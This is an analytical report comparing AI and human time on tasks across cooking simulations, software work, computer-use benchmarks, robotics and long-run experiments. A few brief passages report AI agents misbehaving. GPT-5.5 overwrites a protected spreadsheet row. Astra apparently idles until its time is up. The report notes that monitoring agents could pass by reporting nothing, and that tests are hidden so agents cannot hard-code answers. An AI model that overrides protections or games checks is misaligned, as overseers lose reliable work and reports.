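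The 4% for waiting is also out of date. Developers in the trial typically waited between a few seconds and a couple of minutes for an answer. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses more recent sessions, in which an AI agent worked for an average of 6.3 minutes after a request to write code and 3.5 minutes after a request to explain or test it. At that average, five requests to write code would mean over half an hour of possible waiting for the developer.

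Developers may spend that half hour on other work. Those interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (2026) ran other AI sessions during such gaps, so waiting time on one task became active time on another. METR (2026) found measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who run several agents at once.

Newer recordings still don't separate reading from thinking. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) assigns every moment of a session to exactly one state and separates watching an agent work from reviewing what it produced. It treats code viewing as its own category because a recording alone can't show why someone is looking at the code. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) covers about 66 hours of recordings, but it labels only session phases and whole tasks, such as debugging, and these labels are too coarse to separate the components.

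### Cooking in a simulated kitchen

Researchers rarely split human and AI work into the same parts. *ParaCook* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does so with a cooking game in which a planner, either a person or a language model, directs one to three cooks around a kitchen. The planner has to get all the ordered dishes served as quickly as possible, for instance by having a cook chop fish while rice boils.

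In the game's own units of time, moving one square takes one unit, chopping takes four, washing a plate takes six, and cooking takes 16 in a pot or 24 in a pan. Zhang and colleagues divided the time spent in successful runs into moving, processing (work such as chopping) and waiting, both for people and for OpenAI's GPT-5, which they had prompted to reason step by step.

| Planner and difficulty | Total time (units) | Moving | Processing | Waiting |
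|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, easy | 49.2 | 77% | 15% | 9% |
| People, medium | 77.4 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| People, hard | 73.6 | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5, easy | 54.6 | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5, medium | 92.7 | 81% | 8% | 11% |
| GPT-5, hard | 88.1 | 84% | 11% | 5% |

People and GPT-5 divided their time similarly, but GPT-5's plans took 11% longer on easy orders and 20% longer on medium and hard ones. On hard orders, movement accounted for 13.7 of the 14.6 extra time units, mainly because GPT-5 sent cooks on longer routes. The comparison leaves out failures. GPT-5 completed 57% of the hard orders in the full benchmark, while people completed every order they attempted.

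The clock counts only the cooks' actions, so thinking adds no units. A person who studies the kitchen for ten minutes gets the same time as one who finds the same plan in one minute. The breakdown therefore includes no thinking time, even though the game tests planning.

### Which shares belong to which component

The table below sorts the results into mechanical, waiting and deliberation time. Moving and chopping in the game are listed as mechanical time because that is the closest category, though they don't involve the reading or typing that the term usually covers.

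| Work | Mechanical | Waiting | Deliberation | Cannot be assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' use of health records, from Healio | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure | Chart review 33%, documentation 24%, ordering 17%, other functions about a quarter |
| Developers' computer work, from Xia and colleagues | Navigation 24%, editing 5% | No separate figure | No separate figure | Comprehension 58%, other 13% |
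| Developers with AI allowed, from Becker and colleagues | No separate figure | Waiting for AI 4% | No separate figure | Reviewing and cleaning up AI output 9%, everything else 87% |
| People in the simulated kitchen, from Zhang and colleagues | Moving and processing 90–92% | 8–10% | Not timed | None |
| GPT-5 in the simulated kitchen, from Zhang and colleagues | Moving and processing 89–96% | 4–11% | Not timed | None |

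The deliberation column has no percentages. For the developers Xia and colleagues logged, the mechanical share is 29% if it includes only navigation and editing. It rises to 87% if all of the comprehension time was reading, and the remaining 13% could belong to any category. The doctors' figures don't limit the mechanical share, because the time spent on each function could be mostly clicking and reading or mostly judgment.

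The 87% in the third row is so large because it combines activities as different as writing code, testing it and sitting idle. Writing code would be mostly mechanical for a developer who already knows what to type, but mostly deliberation for one who is working out an algorithm at the keyboard. Reviewing AI output also mixes reading with thinking. Three quarters of the developers in METR's trial said they read every line of AI-generated code, but they read it to decide whether it was right.

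### Whether the shares change with task length

If long tasks contain proportionally more thinking or waiting than short ones, a longer time horizon would reflect a change in the kind of work as well as its length. These studies offer little evidence either way, because they mostly group their results by occupation, experience, project or access to AI rather than by task length. Xia and colleagues found that comprehension took a smaller share of time for senior developers and a larger share in projects that had already released their software. Neither finding shows how that share changes when the same developer moves from a ten-minute task to a four-hour one.

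In the doctors' records, average time per visit was 15% higher in internal medicine than in family medicine, but the proportions of time spent on each activity were similar across specialties. This suggests that the proportions stay stable as total time changes, but only for averages and over a very narrow range.

In the kitchen, medium orders took people 57% longer than easy ones. Processing fell from 15% to 7% of the total time, while waiting rose only from 9% to 10%. Zhang and colleagues attribute changes in processing time mainly to the recipes. The simplest dishes need only chopping and plating, whereas harder ones often include cooking, which happens unattended on the stove. The shares may therefore have changed because the recipes differed, not because the orders took longer.

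METR's labelled recordings could provide a better test because they contain real tasks lasting from minutes to hours. An analyst could sort the 30 recordings without AI by length and compare the shares of coding, reading and idle time. The result wouldn't extend to tasks of a day or a week, because Becker and colleagues asked the developers to split anything they expected to take more than two hours.

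## Reading, typing, searching and operating software: AI speed and AI errors

Knowing whether a developer's mechanical share is 29% or 87% helps predict AI performance only if AI systems handle mechanical work differently from deliberation. They do most mechanical work much faster than people, but their failure rate can still rise with the amount of work. The size of that increase depends on the type of work, such as reading a long text, carrying out a thousand routine steps or clicking through an expense form.

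### Reading, watching and searching

In the aCAPTCHA test, Claude Code took about seven seconds per story and a person would need about 148, so the agent was about 20 times faster. The ratio is probably higher for longer texts, because some of the seven seconds went to working out and sending the answer.

Most of the evidence that errors barely grow with the amount of material comes from video. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the two groups of videos averaged one minute and 45 minutes, each doubling of video length multiplied Gemini's odds of a wrong answer by about 1.15, compared with about 1.8 for the odds of failure with each doubling of human time on METR's software tasks.

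Much of a long video is irrelevant to the question being asked, so METR also ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant stretches. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. At that rate, increasing the relevant footage from one minute to 64 would lower the success rate by about five points.

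As METR also points out, this result may not hold for human time, because a person can answer a question about an hour-long video without watching all of it. Someone who wants to know the colour of a guest's scarf can jump to the guest's entrance and answer within a few minutes. METR found no readily available human times for these tests. Failures might track human time quite well even though they hardly track the length of the video.

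METR suspects that video length matters so little because longer videos don't require more steps. The questions about them are about as long as those about shorter videos and still refer to only a few moments. If so, having more material to take in does little by itself to make a task harder for AI. A question like "How many different customers enter the shop?" would test this better, because a person has to watch nearly all of the footage to answer it.

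Errors do grow with length in at least one test of reading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model in September 2026, includes results from a test that hides eight similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the answer to one of them. Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, which would take a person 13 to 27 hours to read. On conversations of up to a million tokens, or as much as 52 hours of reading, it scored 96.3%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 91.5% to 73.8% between the same two lengths, so the effect of length has shrunk a lot from one model to the next. (These reading times aren't human times for the test either, since a person would use the search box.)

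Searching the web is harder to compare. Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, but OpenAI doesn't report how long it took. The score also doesn't show whether the errors came from the questions that needed the most searching.

### Typing and long routine work

An average typist produces about 0.9 tokens a second. Commercial language models commonly write 50 or more, which makes them at least 55 times as fast. But speed doesn't help if the output has many small items that must all be right.

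Amalgamation means making a task longer by joining many easy items and requiring all of them to be right. (The term comes from the ADeLe study, which rates test questions by the abilities they demand.) If an AI system gets each item right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting all n items right is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ right}) = p^n$$

The program that got three of the clerk's hundred records wrong has a probability p of about 0.97 of getting each record right, which gives it a 5% chance of a perfect batch. With a p of 0.99 the chance is 37%, and with 0.999 it is 90%. If the batch grows from 100 records to 200, human time doubles and the chance of a perfect batch at a p of 0.99 falls from 37% to 13%, although no single record is harder.

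Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find H, the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to a level s:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 steps without error | Chance of 1,000 steps without error | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
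| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets a system do ten times as many steps before it makes an error, though the improvement looks negligible on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that horizons could therefore keep growing exponentially, as METR found they have so far, even as gains in accuracy per step shrink.

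The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and that the system never corrects an error. To test how models behave in practice, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of many five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

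The experiment tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69, so accuracy must have fallen during the run.

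Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was, an effect they call self-conditioning. When the history was correct, length barely reduced the accuracy of models with over 200 billion parameters, but these models also did worse after a history full of errors.

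Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete much longer runs. When Sinha and colleagues asked for the sum of many words in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not get beyond six without reasoning, while GPT-5, with reasoning, handled 2,176 with an accuracy of at least 80%. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, Grok 4 384, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

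GPT-5 made roughly one error in 10,000 steps, if its accuracy was constant. A person who needs three seconds to look up a word and add its number would take an hour and 49 minutes to do 2,176 steps. GPT-5's time horizon on METR's tasks was about two hours and 17 minutes at 50% success, which suggests about 27 minutes at 80% if the usual ratio holds. So at 80% success, GPT-5 could do routine work that takes a person about four times as long as the work it could do in METR's mixture of tasks. Three seconds per step is fast for a person, and a slower pace would make the difference larger.

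This comparison is rough, and adding numbers is much simpler than most office work. A real task has many possible actions, and some are harder than others. Sinha and colleagues also contrast the models with people, who usually improve with practice, but they did not test people on the task, and someone adding 2,176 numbers by hand would probably make a mistake too.

Later work supports the finding that length alone causes errors. *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy falls quickly as the number of steps grows, even when each step is simple, in models of different sizes. It argues that a system can be reliable over long runs only if the task is split into parts.

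Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this splitting to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. When leading models of 2025 had to produce the whole solution, they usually succeeded with five or six disks (up to 63 moves) and almost always failed with more.

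Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate model call that received only the information needed for that move. They repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p and all the wrong calls agree with each other, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct, requiring a lead of three votes to accept a move results in one error in about 970,000 moves, which gives a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without an error. Requiring a lead of four reduces the rate to one error in 96 million moves and raises that chance to 99%. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, and fairly small models without reasoning were sufficient.

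Voting works only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model misreads a smudged digit the same way every time, the misreading wins the vote. Meyerson and colleagues also assume that someone has already divided the task into steps. This is easy to do for the clerk's records, but working out the steps would be most of the technician's work on the faulty database.

The formula's other assumption, that errors are never corrected, is too pessimistic even for small models. *ReflectPO* (2026) examines runs by Qwen3-8B on two multi-turn tests of software tool use. Between 79% and 96% of the runs contained an error, depending on the test, and the model later recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps. At that rate, a system with 99% accuracy per step completes 100 steps 44% of the time instead of 37%. If it recovered from 90% of its errors, it would complete them 90%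 of the time, so noticing and correcting errors can matter as much as making fewer of them.

### Operating software

A person needs about 1.3 seconds to point at a button and click it, according to Kieras's standard times. An AI agent that works from the screen has to receive a screenshot, work out what it shows, and send the click, so its speed advantage is smaller here than in reading and writing.

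*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim or completing a visa application. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, 48 times as long as in the first OSWorld. In OpenAI's simulation of response times, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on the subset that works offline, and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. Compared with the human median for the full set, Astra is about 2.4 times as fast as a person, far below the factor of 20 for the short stories. It also earned only 72.6% of the available credit, so many of its runs must have left the task unfinished.

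The agents also write a lot. In XLANG Lab's tests, GPT-5.5 produced about 37,000 tokens per task, which would take an average typist more than 11 hours, and Claude Opus 4.8 produced about 224,000. Much of this was presumably reasoning that a person would do silently.

Opus 4.8 did best in these tests, completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning 54.8% of the credit. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and an agent has to pass all of them to complete it. If the agent had passed each one independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed fewer than one task in ten million. The checkpoints clearly aren't independent, because an agent that gets one part of a task right tends to get the others right too. The formula for amalgamation therefore describes these tasks badly, even though they are long and allow no missed checkpoints.

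Longer tasks were still harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task.

Most of the tasks that were quick for people were not easy for the agents, however. XLANG Lab called a task easy for people if it takes under 30 minutes, and easy for agents if five models earned more than 70% of the credit on average. Of the tasks that were easy for people, 11.1% were easy for agents, 44.4% were of medium difficulty and 44.4% were hard. These shares are one, four and four ninths, so the group may contain as few as nine tasks, with only one easy for agents. The five-model average also includes models much weaker than the best one.

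The paper's explanations for these results are not easy to reconcile. When it compares people with agents, it attributes the difference on short tasks to perception and interaction. A person can close a moving pop-up easily and see whether an edited video looks right, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots can't do either reliably. Elsewhere the paper says that agents fail mainly because they lose track of instructions, miss messages that arrive during the work, guess when they should ask the user, and submit results without checking them, rather than because they struggle with basic interface control or coding.

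Both explanations can be true if basic control means clicking on things that don't move. In one booking task, the agent correctly locates a pop-up's close button in the screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time the agent clicks. Only six of the 108 tasks involve a screen that keeps changing, though, while 30 involve editing images, sound, video or 3D models. Forty-three depend on information that isn't stated outright, such as employee details that appear only in an old report, and this was among the things the agents handled worst. (A task can belong to several of these groups.) Perception and timing may explain the failures on some short tasks, but probably not most failures in the benchmark.

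Clicking seems to have been the main problem once. METR cites the original OSWorld paper, which attributed 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks. More recently, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong, mostly because the scoring method had rejected a valid result. Among the genuine failures, errors in planning and checking were more common than errors in finding and operating things on the screen.

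AI agents still miss some clicks. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals and found click errors among the remaining causes of failure. Claude Opus 5, one of the best models, scored 75.7%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating small items on professional software screens, OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every miss ended the task, an agent with 92.7% accuracy would have only a 22% chance of completing 20 clicks. But an agent can often see in the next screenshot that nothing happened and try again, so missed clicks don't accumulate the way addition errors do.

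Agents can also avoid much of the clicking. In XLANG Lab's tests, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on writing code, editing files and using programming interfaces, so a short script might replace an hour of a person's work in menus. But this approach has its own risks, as in a purchasing task where GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows.

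METR estimated in 2025 that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. The estimate relied on overall scores and an assumed slope for the curve, and it covered WebArena, a set of website tasks, and the first version of OSWorld. Inaccurate clicks may not explain the short horizon on WebArena, because agents there could read the page's code instead of looking at a screenshot.

Scores on the original OSWorld have since risen so high that the test is of little use for measuring the best systems. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top agent at 90.2% on the corrected version of the test. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists newer scores for the longer tasks. The last column of the table below applies METR's assumed slope to the share of tasks completed, treating every task as if it took a human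 the median time of 96 minutes.

| Model | Credit earned | Tasks completed | Who ran the test | Rough 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 65 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta | 40 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI | 31 minutes |
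| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab | 20 minutes |

The first OSWorld provides a check on the 20-minute horizon for Opus 4.8. XLANG Lab reports that the model scored 83.5% on the corrected version, where the median human time is about two minutes. The same calculation then gives a horizon of 13 minutes. On METR's software tasks, the earlier Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which is 36 times the 20 minutes for Opus 4.8. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 puts that ratio between 16 and about 200.

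All of these horizons could be too long, because the calculation assumes that success rises steeply as tasks get shorter. For Opus 4.7, it gives a horizon of 17 minutes and predicts 38% success on a 30-minute task, but the model completed no more than 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes. The ratio is still large enough to suggest that operating software remains much harder for AI than the time it takes humans would imply. But the failures that Qian and XLANG Lab describe suggest that the difficulty is mostly in keeping track of the task and checking the result, not in the mechanical part of the work.

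### Physical action against the clock

An agent can take a long time over one of METR's programming tasks and still succeed. By contrast, Zhan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal*, tested AI agents on 18 simulated tasks in which two robot arms have to finish an action before the opportunity passes. In some tasks, the agent's own action starts the time limit, as when it applies glue to a broken handle and has to attach the handle before the glue dries. In others, the agent can see the event coming, as when milk is about to boil over, or gets no warning, as when a cup falls.

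An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took an average of 12 seconds to decide on each move, and the world kept changing in the meantime. To measure the effect of this delay, Zhan and colleagues also counted only a tenth or a hundredth of the agent's computing time, while keeping the robot arms at the same speed. The table shows the average score for each kind of task, with the average time available in brackets.

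| Condition | Agent starts the clock (21.8 s) | Visible warning (18.1 s) | No warning (2.2 s) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent, real time | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent, a tenth of computing time | 27.8% | 30.6% | 11.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent, a hundredth of computing time | 41.7% | 44.4% | 52.3% | 46.1% |
| People controlling the arms, real time | 91.1% | 97.8% | 67.2% | 85.4% |

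In real time, an agent that takes 12 seconds to decide can't catch a cup that falls in two seconds. In tasks where the agent starts the clock, it usually has time for one decision, but the task often needs several. A task with a single goal earns no credit until it is complete, so the zero scores don't mean that the agent made no progress. In some runs it completed the first movement but ran out of time before the last.

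With computing time cut to a hundredth, each decision took only 0.12 seconds, but the agent still failed more than half the time. It came fairly close to people on the tasks without warning, which allow the least time, but did far worse than people on tasks that allow more. Slow computing therefore can't explain the remaining failures on the longer tasks. Some of them probably came from difficulty chaining several movements correctly, which would be a problem even without a time limit.

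Zhan and colleagues also slowed the simulation for the human operators, who scored 100% when it ran at a hundredth of normal speed. That score isn't a fair comparison with the agent's 46.1%, because the operators had more time to move as well as to think.

Faster computing did not always help the agent. When Zhan and colleagues cut the counted computing time from a tenth to a hundredth, the agent's score fell on 16.7% of the test scenes. In one conveyor-belt task, it saved 3.2 seconds of computing before first closing the gripper but spent 4.4 seconds on extra looks and arm movements.

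Part of the problem was that the agent lacked information about when to act. In a separate test with fixed delays, Zhan and colleagues gave the agent a signal when its chance to act had begun and showed it how much time remained. This raised its score from 50.3% to 58.1% where decisions took less than 6% of the available time, but only from 10.8% to 12.2% where they took 20% or more, because timing information is little help to an agent that can't decide before the deadline.

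## Waiting for results and working through many checks

In research and software work, an agent often finishes its own part in minutes, then waits hours for a training run or a large test. The wait adds to the human time for the task but doesn't necessarily make the task harder. The result can make the task easier by showing the agent what went wrong while there is still time to fix it, but human time doesn't reflect this help.

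### Active time and waiting time

Suppose a researcher spends two hours setting up an experiment and reading the results, and the experiment runs for six hours in between. An agent that does the researcher's part 20 times as fast needs six minutes for it, so the whole task takes six hours and six minutes instead of eight hours, which is 1.3 times as fast. If the experiment ran for 60 hours, the agent would be only 3% faster than the researcher. Its chance of getting the experiment right could be the same in both cases, since the extra 54 hours of running time add no work for it.

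*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework developed at Meta, describes what AI agents should be able to do for their users. It sorts tasks into five tiers by the active time a competent person would need, excluding waiting. The tiers are less than a minute, up to an hour, up to a day, up to a week, and longer.

D'Oro and colleagues say they use human time because it puts different kinds of agent on one scale, including humanoid robots and agents that write code, search the web or operate a computer. They don't explain why they exclude waiting, but the exclusion suits that purpose. Suppose a robot spends 45 minutes assembling and gluing a chair, and the glue then dries for 12 hours. By active time, this is a second-tier task. Including the drying would move it up to the third tier, next to building a basic web application with user logins, even though the drying requires no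 work from the robot.

The framework also leaves out speed and responsiveness, so it loses little by ignoring waits. Someone who wants to know when the chair will be ready still has to add the 12-hour wait.

METR's scale probably includes very little waiting for other people. Its tasks are all self-contained, as METR (2026) points out, whereas most tasks that take people months require collaboration. A horizon of several months on METR's suite wouldn't show whether an agent can manage a project that stops for a week until a colleague replies.

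### How agents handle a wait

An agent can still fail by handling waiting badly, for example by giving up on a run too early or sitting idle when it could be doing something else. To plan around a six-hour run, it needs some idea of how long things take and how much time has passed.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested these skills, though not specifically with slow runs. They gave three agents 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and asked them to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did each task three times with different periods, and the longest period was typically 16 times the shortest. In separate tests, the agents predicted how long a task would take them and estimated how long a finished run had taken.

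| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error in following a requested time | 2.9-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as much | 1.9-fold | 5.0-fold | 12.1-fold |
| Typical error in predicting its own working time | 2.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
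| Typical error in looking back, without timestamps or other clues | About 2.6-fold | 5.4-fold | About 2.6-fold |

Language models have no internal clock, so they depend on clues such as the timestamps in a log. With a tool that showed the elapsed time, the agents estimated almost exactly how long finished runs had taken. But when Fable had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, counted the 75 seconds from then, and answered after 15 minutes. An agent waiting for an experiment can presumably track time well enough if it remembers to check a clock.

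Agents sometimes ended on time without having worked the whole period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra had used tools and ended on time. In 11 of them it was still working near the end, in 24 it was re-checking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then slept until the time was up. The prompt had asked it to work for the full period, so sleeping may have been an attempt to comply. An agent's elapsed time is therefore ambiguous, as are the idle stretches in METR's recordings of developers.

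Extra time seldom improved the result either. Between the shortest and longest requested times, Astra's score rose on 23% of tasks and stayed the same on 64%, so it fell on about 13%. If the falls were chance variation between runs, a similar number of the rises probably were too, so the extra time helped on about 10% of tasks. On some tasks it helped a lot. In one office task from OSWorld 2.0, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

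In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes a program he wrote to coordinate several agents on long projects. One project was to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well. The agents handled slow runs poorly, spending a lot of time waiting and so getting little done in the time available. Greenblatt thinks better prompting could easily fix some of this.

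How much an agent loses by idling depends on the deadline. If each experiment takes an hour, an agent that runs one at a time gets 24 results in 24 hours, while one that runs four at a time gets 96. Without a deadline, the first agent can get 96 results in four days. But the main limits on Greenblatt's agents were a shortage of good ideas and poor choices about which to pursue, so more results might not have helped them much.

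### Watching training runs and writing serving code

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) seems to offer a direct comparison between a job that is mostly waiting and one that is mostly active work. From 1 August to 18 October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without human help an estimated 79% of their assignments to monitor training runs for problems. They completed an estimated 25% of their assignments without help when the job was to write the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

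Neither figure comes with a human time, so the two kinds of assignment may differ in length as well as in kind. OpenAI's results by length are separate and combine different kinds of research task:

| Estimated human effort | Success without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

We can use these results to estimate how large a difference in length would explain the gap. In October, the odds of success fell from 0.85 in the shorter band to 0.54 in the longer one. If the odds fall by the same factor with every doubling of length, as in METR's formula, the serving code would have to take people about 39 times as long as the monitoring. With the March figures, where success drops more steeply, 11 times would be enough. A ten-hour coding job is 40 times as long as a 15-minute check on a run, so length alone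 could explain the gap, but only if the two categories differ that much on average.

It's also unclear how to measure the length of a monitoring job. Someone who watches a 12-hour training run may look at the graphs for ten minutes in total. EconoTimes describes the bands as estimates of human effort, which suggests ten minutes rather than 12 hours, but doesn't report how OpenAI treats waiting. Monitoring may also look easier than it is because many runs have no problems, and an agent can succeed on those by reporting nothing.

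OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March may partly reflect that change. The 79% figure is consistent with the idea that waiting adds little difficulty, but testing this properly would require comparing assignments with equal active time and different waits.

### Why cheap checks make long tasks easier

A reliable check after each item can remove most of the difficulty that amalgamation adds. Suppose an agent gets each piece of a program right with probability p, tests it, and tries again whenever the test fails. If correct pieces always pass and the test catches a share c of the wrong ones, the chance that a piece is right once it has passed is

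$$q = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

If p is 90%, a program of 100 pieces would almost certainly fail without tests. The table shows how better tests improve its chances of success.

| Share of wrong pieces the test catches | Chance that all 100 pieces are right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 33% |
| 99% | 89% |
| 100% | 100% |

Even with a perfect test, the agent needs an average of only 1.11 attempts per piece, 11% more than if it tried each piece once. The calculation assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, so it is too optimistic if the agent misunderstands a piece and repeats the same mistake. Having more pieces still lowers the chance of overall success unless the test is perfect, but the test's quality can matter far more than the number of pieces.

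The agent must also have enough time to run the check repeatedly. A test suite that takes one minute can run 1,440 times in a day, whereas a training run that takes a week gives 13 results in three months. Long waits for each result are an important exception to the idea that waiting leaves difficulty unchanged, because they give the agent fewer chances to correct itself. Two projects with the same active time can therefore differ in difficulty because of their waits, and the tiers in ADEPTS would not reflect this difference.

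Training a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, is also harder when success takes a long time to confirm, as Newsroom America notes.

### An estimated 20-fold difference

Greenblatt thinks agents can do much more when they can easily check their work. He estimates that their 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that take little effort and few resources to verify and need few new ideas than on METR's suite. He had previously expected a factor of about four, and he now considers well over 100 plausible. He based this judgment mostly on his own trials and demonstrations he had seen, and didn't derive it from a set of tasks with known human times.

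Cotra gives a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, the model Greenblatt was using in early 2026. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six 40-hour weeks. METR's wide confidence interval gives a range from under three to 33 weeks. Greenblatt estimated between a month and several years for the best public models as of 1 March, provided the AI could spend about as much as the human work would cost.

He predicted that by the end of 2026, the horizon on these tasks would be years to decades at 50% success but more like hours or days at 90% success. With a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, and a 90% horizon of 16 hours, METR's formula gives a slope β of 0.46, about half the slope for o3. On such a flat curve, task length would be a much weaker predictor of whether the agent succeeds.

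Greenblatt gives two reasons why checks that are easy to run help so much. Companies can use them to train models, and the agent can use them while it works, by writing tests and improving its solution until it passes. He thinks the second matters more. In his view, agents do much better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks that only their developers can check during training, but only slightly better on those than on tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

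Greenblatt's largest trials were two software projects that he thought would take three to 30 person-years. He thought the agents did three to 12 months of useful work on them. One program roughly matched or beat an existing commercial product in some respects, but it lacked features and had bugs. The other was mostly worse than the best free alternative, and its code was low quality. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing instructions, and he had to remind the agents to keep going because they tended to stop early.

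These trials show a lot of progress, but METR's scale counts only tasks that the agent completes. An agent fails by that standard if it stops after twelve months of useful work on a three-year project, which is a third of the total, or after three months on a 30-year project, which is less than 1%.

The AI research project with the slow runs was also easy to verify, but the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. Easy verification wasn't enough when the task also required new ideas and the judgment to choose between them. METR's suite may also be easier for agents than ordinary work, since Greenblatt estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies.

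### Rebuilding existing programs

The *MirrorCode* benchmark measures performance on the kind of task Greenblatt describes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built it with METR, which also funded it (Rein, 2026). An agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code or using the internet. The programs include compression tools, programming-language interpreters, and software for biologists.

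The agent can get feedback very easily, because it can run the original program as often as it likes to see its output. It also has the documentation, a set of example tests, and a tool that scores its code against them without ending the session. To solve a task, its program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden tests, which on average make up 34% of the total. Epoch AI hides these so that an agent can't succeed by copying the right answers into a table.

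Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, so Claude was roughly 6 to 49 times as fast. Even the best versions strictly count as failures, because they failed one of the 2,001 tests, which covered a rarely used command.

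Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. A single attempt at one of the largest programs took the 19 days mentioned in the title and cost $2,600. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

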